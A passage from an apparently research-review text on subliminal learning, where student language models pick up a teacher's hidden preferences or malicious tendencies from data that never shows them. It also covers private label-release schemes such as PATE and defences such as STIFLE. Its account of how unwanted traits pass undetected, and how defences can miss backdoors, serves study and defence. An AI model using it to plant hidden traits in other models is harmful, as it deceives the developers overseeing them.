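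The best evidence for this kind of link comes from Madl, who gave teachers a preference for a company name and excluded the name's token from the student's loss. The student's probability for the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value. When Madl changed the name's output vector so that it no longer overlapped with those of neighbouring tokens, the transfer almost disappeared, while random changes of the same size left it intact. Neighbouring tokens are often related in meaning, so transfer through them is less surprising than transfer through numbers.

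Entanglement doesn't explain the owl experiments well. Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data and still got transfer, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Blank and colleagues add that a student with a learned preference for cats never names cats as its least favourite animal, which it might do if training had simply made the word "cat" more likely.

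Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to divergence tokens, the rare positions at which teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that leaving these out of training mostly removes the transfer. This locates the signal but doesn't explain how the student turns it into a preference.

In small models, the signal that carries a trait from teacher to student can be very simple. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training sequences with one drawn at random, based only on how often the teacher began a sequence with each number. In Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, and in OLMo models, 5% to 36% did. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so their order seems to matter more in those models.

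### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues argue that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, and that a student trained on the teacher's outputs learns a similar vector. They measured the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with and without the prompt, and the student's as the average change caused by training. They then tested both:

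- **Teacher:** Removing the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer. Adding the vector without any system prompt produced transfer.
- **Student:** Undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the acquired preference. Adding the vector to the original model produced the preference without training.

The theory also predicts which traits transfer. For four animals, the vector couldn't make the original model express the preference, and none of those preferences passed to a student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) compared several measures for predicting transfer across 12 settings, always with the same base model for teacher and student. The effect of steering with the teacher's vector correlated with actual transfer at 0.35 to 0.81, while the correlations for two measures based on entangled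 tokens ranged from −0.13 to 0.44.

Zhao and Zhong also found that transfer is often imprecise. When a teacher was told to prefer emerald, the student's probability of "green" rose by a larger factor than its probability of "emerald". In 75% of their 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A broad shift along a direction that related traits share would produce this pattern.

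The steering account has two weaknesses. First, Blank and colleagues got no transfer when they trained all of a student's weights, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, but Tang and colleagues got transfer in a small Pythia model under both conditions at once. Second, the account fits skills less well than preferences. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on the random-network task, and its R² of 0.39 matched their student's. When they added 0.5 to every input, the vector's R² fell to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29. On letter counting, the best vector reached 48.8%, compared with the student's 59.8%. They tried vectors at only one layer at a time, so a more flexible form of steering might do better.

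Two other papers suggest that the student learns something like a hidden system prompt. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the added weights mattered only at the formatting tokens that mark the turns of a conversation, and that training without this formatting removed the effect. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), making the student's training more like learning a new system prompt strengthened transfer and produced it in Llama 3 models that had shown little before. Both results fit the steering account, but they also suggest that the effect depends on details of the training set-up.

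### Drift along a trait direction

Liu and colleagues explain how such a weak signal builds up during training. They define the preference gap of an output as its log probability under the owl prompt minus its average log probability under neutral prompts. For outputs that the owl-loving teacher wrote, the expected gap is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, so it can't be negative. Suppose the prompt makes the teacher pick an odd number 55% of the time instead of 50%. The average gap is then:

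0.55 log(0.55/0.50) + 0.45 log(0.45/0.50) ≈ 0.005

One number provides almost no information about the prompt, but over 100,000 numbers the gap adds up to about 500. If the prompt changes the student's own probabilities in a similar way, each example moves the student slightly towards the trait on average, and these shifts accumulate.

The experiments are consistent with this explanation. A single example's gap had a correlation of only 0.05 to 0.27 with its immediate effect on the student. When Liu and colleagues sorted examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each for 200 steps, a group's average gap had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.85 with its student's drift. Averaging within groups raises correlations by removing noise, so the higher figures don't show that the effect of an individual example became more predictable. Stronger evidence comes from penalizing drift during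 training, which cut the share of Qwen's answers that named owls from 30.7% to 1.7%.

Drift doesn't always change behaviour. Llama students of malicious teachers drifted in the expected direction but gave malicious answers less than 1% of the time. The theory is also compatible with steering vectors, since it describes how training moves a student along one.

Different traits may pass to the student through different mechanisms. In Madl's experiments, a preference for a single word depended on the output vectors, but a tendency to agree with users' false claims depended mostly on the rest of the network. Steering is the mechanism with the most direct experimental support for simple preferences that come from a system prompt.

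### From a small supervisor to a larger student

Most of this evidence comes from teachers and students with the same base model, and in the experiments on skills the teacher was also better at the task than the student. A weak supervisor usually has a different base model and is worse at the task. The gradient argument doesn't apply to models of different sizes, because a change in one model's weights has no counterpart in the other's. Steering vectors may not carry over well either. Blank and colleagues found that steering OLMo with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen produced when prompted to have that trait.

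Links between output tokens may carry over more easily between models of different sizes. Madl found that these links transferred single-word preferences regardless of the starting weights, and argues that separately trained models develop similar links. If so, a small supervisor could pass on such a preference to a larger student with the same vocabulary.

Tang and colleagues tested this direction with soft labels. The student wrote text, and the teacher gave its probabilities for the next token at every position. A teacher with 160 million parameters passed on a preference for bears to every larger Pythia model they tried, up to 2.8 billion parameters. When the larger models were the teachers, the small model picked up little of their preference.

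But most of this transfer was probably explicit in the soft labels. Although the text never mentioned bears, the labels covered the whole vocabulary, so they included the teacher's higher probability for "bear". In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, the researchers removed all animal names from the loss. Almost none of the preference then passed from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one, though some still passed between copies of the same model.

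Tang and colleagues also made teachers weaker than their students by pairing models from different stages of pretraining. With soft labels, teachers taken after 2,000 steps passed on the preference to students from later stages in all 33 comparisons. Later teachers had a stronger preference but passed on almost none of it to students taken after 2,000 steps. With sampled numbers, students with more pretraining also generally picked up more of the preference. The soft labels again included animal names, and most of the models had only 160 million parameters.

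A classification label can carry less information about a trait than these outputs can. If a supervisor sorts news items into business, sport and politics, even its soft labels don't include a probability for "bear". It could pass on the trait only through small shifts among the three classes, and the results with numbers suggest that a larger student would rarely learn much from those shifts.

The risk is greater when a strong model labels data for a copy of itself, as in the second round of the method by Shi and colleagues and in EleutherAI's relabelling experiments. The teacher and student then share a base model, so an unwanted trait that the teacher acquired when it was the student could pass to the new student through answers that show no sign of it.

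## Which limits on the output reduce leakage, and what supervision do they cost?

A supervisor's owner can reduce leakage by disclosing less, but most ways of doing so also remove the confidence information that makes soft labels useful. Of the common measures, only added noise can provably limit what the labels reveal about any single training example. The noise reduces the quality of supervision least when the supervisors mostly agree and the student needs few labels.

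### Hiding, rounding and rescaling

The simplest limits change the output after the supervisor has computed it:

| Limit | What it removes | Supervision lost | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | Confidence and the ranking of the other classes | Knowledge of which labels to doubt, which made a large difference in the slot-filling test by Cui and colleagues | Membership, and traits in generated text |
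| Top few probabilities | The smallest probabilities, which helped students recover memorised answers | Calibration, if the student treats missing classes as impossible | Whatever the remaining probabilities contain |
| Rounding | Small differences between labels | Very little at temperature 1, more at high temperatures | Coarser versions of the same information |
| Lower temperature | Differences between confident labels | Calibrated confidence | Everything, if the recipient has exact labels and knows the temperature |

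If a supervisor samples its answers, users can estimate its probabilities by repeating the same query, even when it returns only decisions. Limiting the output to the top few probabilities hides nothing on a two-class task, because the probability of one class determines the other.

Rounding probabilities to two decimal places should weaken supervision very little, because no probability moves by more than 0.005 and the student's gradient q − p hardly changes. But a rounded label of 0.99 could stand for anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which corresponds to logits from 4.2 to 5.3. Someone trying to solve for the supervisor's weights would have a range for each item instead of an equation.

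Rounding protects uncertain labels least. A label rounded to 0.50 still fixes the logit to within 0.02, so enough such labels could still narrow down the weights. Rounding also removes the ranking of very unlikely classes. In the example from Hinton and colleagues, probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ would both become zero, and raising the temperature could not restore them.

### Private voting

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced a design with a formal guarantee, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE). It works as follows:

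1. The owner splits the private data into separate parts and trains one teacher on each.
2. The teachers vote on the class of a public, unlabelled example.
3. The owner adds random noise to each class's vote count.
4. The student receives only the class with the highest noisy count.
5. After a fixed number of labels, the teachers stop answering, and the owner releases only the student.

The guarantee is differential privacy, which means that changing any one training example barely changes the probability of any output. Formally, for any two datasets that differ in one example, the probability of any set of outputs under one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

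Each training example belongs to one teacher, so changing it can change only one vote. Without noise, that vote could still decide a close result. Papernot and colleagues draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, whose scale b sets its typical size. With two classes and a lead of d votes, the chance that noise reverses the result is:

(2 + d/b) / (4e^(d/b))

Suppose there are 100 teachers and b is 20. A vote of 90 to 10 has a lead of 80, and noise reverses it 2.7% of the time. A vote of 52 to 48 has a lead of 4, and noise reverses it 45% of the time, so the label is little better than a coin flip. With 250 teachers split in the same proportions, the chances of a reversal fall to about 0.01% and 38%.

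Clear votes also reveal less about the private data than close votes do. If one of 250 teachers switches sides in the 90% vote, the leading label's chance of being the output stays at 99.99%. In the 52% vote, the same switch lowers that chance from 62% to 60%, so the output depends noticeably on that one teacher. Close votes also produce the least reliable labels.

Papernot and colleagues tested PATE with 250 teachers. The last column of the table shows a model trained on all the private data without protection:

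| Task | Labels | ε | Student's accuracy | Unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 2.04 | 98.00% | 99.18% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.10% | 99.18% |
| Photographed house numbers | 500 | 5.04 | 82.72% | 92.80% |
| Photographed house numbers | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.66% | 92.80% |
| Income from census records | 500 | 2.66 | 83% | 85% |
| Hospital readmission of diabetic patients | 500 | 1.44 | 93.94% | 93.81% |

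δ was 10⁻⁶ for house numbers and 10⁻⁵ for the rest. An ε of 2.04 allows one example to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 7.7, while 8.19 allows a factor of about 3,600. These are worst-case limits, and actual leakage may be much lower, but the second is too loose to be very reassuring. These values of ε also depend on the private data, so publishing them safely would require further noise.

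PATE replaces one strong supervisor with many weak teachers, each trained on a small part of the data. On the digits, the average teacher was right 83.9% of the time, the noisy vote 93.2% and the student 98.0%. The student was more accurate than its labels partly because it also learned from thousands of unlabelled images. It had no advantage in size or pretraining over a single teacher, so this isn't a test of weak-to-strong supervision in the usual sense. A strong student should still tolerate the noise fairly well, because the errors it adds are random. Mistakes that most of the teachers share would remain in the labels.

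The number of labels is a more serious problem. The paper's general formula, which ignores how far the teachers agree, gives an ε of about 84 for 5,000 labels at this noise level and a δ of 10⁻⁵. Cui and colleagues used 5,000 weak labels for science questions, and a guarantee with so large an ε would be practically meaningless. Few-shot prompting needs far fewer labels. Each label adds at most 0.1 to ε, so five labels in a fixed prompt would give an ε of at most 0.5, however many questions the strong model then answers.

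Later versions of PATE avoid using privacy budget on poor labels. In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) withhold the label when the teachers disagree and, in one variant, also when the student already predicts the teachers' answer confidently. They add noise to this decision too, because withholding a label also reveals something about the votes. They also replace Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which produces fewer extreme values. On a character-recognition task, these changes cut ε to a quarter or less and raised accuracy. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) found Gaussian noise close to the best choice within a broader family.

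Refusing to answer, like confidence filtering, leaves the student without labels for the hardest examples. *Private Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Noisy Labels* (2022) instead checks the labels after the vote and treats examples whose labels are probably wrong as unlabelled. This method outperformed the original PATE.

The guarantee also has to cover every query, because someone who can repeat a query can estimate the vote counts from the noisy answers, as *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (2022) shows.

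### Releasing a noisy distribution

PATE's vote counts form a kind of soft label, and releasing only the winner distorts it. If 100 teachers split 90 to 10 and the noise scale is b = 20, a student that averages many noisy winners learns a probability of 0.97 for the majority class instead of 0.90.

Papernot and colleagues trained students to classify house numbers using labels from 50 teachers, without added noise. They compared labels that gave only the winning class with labels that gave the teachers' combined probabilities, which reveal more. Students trained on the probabilities were more accurate, but the researchers judged the gain too small to justify the extra privacy loss.

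Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They add Gaussian noise to the counts, divide by the number of teachers, and give the student all the resulting shares. On credit-card records and photographs of faces, students trained on these shares were about as accurate as, or more accurate than, students trained only on the class with the highest noisy count, for the same stated privacy loss.

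The two conclusions can be reconciled. PATE's general privacy bound covers the noisy counts, and anyone who has those counts can work out the noisy winner, so the bound is the same whichever is released. But Papernot and colleagues got much lower values of ε by using the fact that clear votes have a nearly certain winner. This lowered ε from 5.80 to 2.04 for the 100 digit labels, and from about 26 to 8.19 for the 1,000 house-number labels. Noisy counts vary just as much when the teachers agree, so an owner who releases them loses this reduction.

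Noisy shares are also imprecise. In the example with 100 teachers, each share has a standard deviation of 0.28, so a true share of 0.90 could easily come out as 0.62 or 1.18. Because the errors average to zero, the shares are usable for training on many similar examples but poor for filtering individual ones.

The main benefit of noisy vote shares may be fairness. Noise reverses close votes most often, so groups with many borderline cases lose the most accuracy when the student receives only the winning labels. Tran and Fioretto found that noisy shares narrowed the gap between groups without using information about group membership.

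*Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead passes on the distribution through single votes. Suppose 100 teachers all give the news item about the football club a probability of 0.55 for business, 0.35 for sport and 0.10 for politics. If each teacher samples its vote independently, the vote counts will be close to 55, 35 and 10. An owner who releases only answers with at least 70 votes would almost never release anything.

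Hot PATE coordinates the sampling by giving every teacher the same random numbers. In each round, it draws a number u(k) from an exponential distribution for each class k, and each teacher votes for the class with the largest p(k)/u(k). Each teacher still selects class k with its own probability p(k), but teachers with the same probabilities now always vote for the same class. All 100 teachers choose "business" in 55% of rounds, "sport" in 35% and "politics" in 10%. The student's sampled labels average to the soft label, and each label has unanimous support.

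Real teachers differ, but two teachers that place 10% of their probability on different classes still vote for the same class about 82% of the time. One teacher's data affects only one vote, so the privacy guarantee is the same as with independent sampling.

Cohen and colleagues compared coordinated and independent sampling using 10,000 prompts for Llama 3 8B. Each prompt contained the same 100 three-digit numbers and one private number, and asked the model to name a number from the list. With coordinated sampling, about 20% of the votes went to answers that received at least 2,000 votes each. Independent sampling reached that share only when the vote threshold was 250 or lower. The threshold is a proxy for privacy loss, which they did not compute for this test, and they did not train a student on the results.

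Hot PATE is the most promising of these designs for preserving a supervisor's uncertainty. But it needs the teachers' probabilities, or many samples to estimate them, and every released label still uses some of the privacy budget.

### Models trained to resist distillation

A company may also want to stop competitors from copying its model through its soft labels. Some defences alter the soft labels before releasing them, while others train the model to produce less useful ones. Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, take the second approach. For each class, they measure the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the soft labels of individual images and the average soft label for that class. If every image of a dog gets the same soft label, the divergence is zero, and the label shows only that the image is of a dog.

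Training penalises this divergence at the temperature where it is largest, because a recipient can rescale the probabilities. Ye and colleagues call a model undistillable if its students do no better than students trained without a teacher, on true labels with label smoothing. Their models met this standard with eight teacher-student pairs and seven distillation methods. In one pair, the protected teacher was 78.7% accurate and an ordinary version was 77.8% accurate. The protected teacher's best student reached 78.6%, and the same student trained without a teacher reached 78.8%.

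The owner therefore loses no accuracy, but the student loses nearly everything a soft label adds to a hard one. This would be a serious loss in weak supervision, where the student needs to know which labels to doubt. The standard is also less protective than its name suggests, because it compares the student with one that has true labels. Someone without true labels could still learn a good deal from the protected model's decisions. Ye and colleagues measured students' accuracy but not the leakage of private training data.

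Methods for resisting distillation have often failed in practice. In the same tests, students gained at least slightly from models protected by each of seven earlier methods.

### Defences against trait transfer

Differential privacy limits the influence of individual training examples, so it doesn't stop a trait that all the teachers share. Someone who wants to block an unwanted trait has to change how the student learns or remove the trait afterwards. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, describe several existing methods and add their own, STIFLE:

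| Method | What it does | Must the developer know the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Adds the system prompt that produces the trait to the student's training examples | Yes |
| Masking divergence tokens | Leaves those tokens out of the student's training | Yes |
| Removing a steering vector | Cancels the change in the student's activations | Yes |
| Consensus decoding | Keeps the student from expressing a trait carried by a minority of the datasets for a task | Unclear, but most datasets must be free of it |
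| STIFLE | Finds and removes a change in the weights that many datasets from one teacher have in common | No |

Inoculation prompting tells the student to have the trait during training, and the trait then stays weak when the prompt is removed. A plausible explanation is that the prompt already shifts the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, so training changes the weights less. This method keeps every label, but a developer has to suspect a specific trait, such as a love of owls, to write the prompt.

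Consensus decoding is applied when the model generates an answer, so the student may still have learned the trait. Egan and colleagues state in their abstract that all existing defences require knowing the trait, but the only requirement they mention for consensus decoding is having several datasets.

STIFLE assumes that a teacher's trait, such as a preference for owls, leaves roughly the same trace in all the data it generates, while code, summaries and number sequences each train different skills. The method fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records the change in weights. It then looks for a direction in which the weight changes have a large average relative to their variance.

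Suppose the changes average 1 along the trait direction, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 5 along a skill direction, with a standard deviation of 3. The plain average points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 1/0.04 = 25 for the trait and 5/9 ≈ 0.6 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely towards the trait. With many directions, the method multiplies the average change by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which has the same effect.

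Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on animal preferences in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, with ten kinds of training data. They estimated the direction from nine kinds and removed it from the student trained on the tenth. In the examples they highlight, some amount of removal eliminated the preference without hurting performance on the task. Subtracting the direction five to eight times over damaged the model, but the model then named the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, so they could identify the trait without knowing what to look for.

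STIFLE needs the student's weights and several varied datasets from the same teacher. It returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a developer has to inspect the result. It can also miss a trait that appears only in certain situations, such as a backdoor. The experiments covered only simple preferences that came from a system prompt, and they used a single base model, which the teacher and student shared, as in most work on trait transfer.
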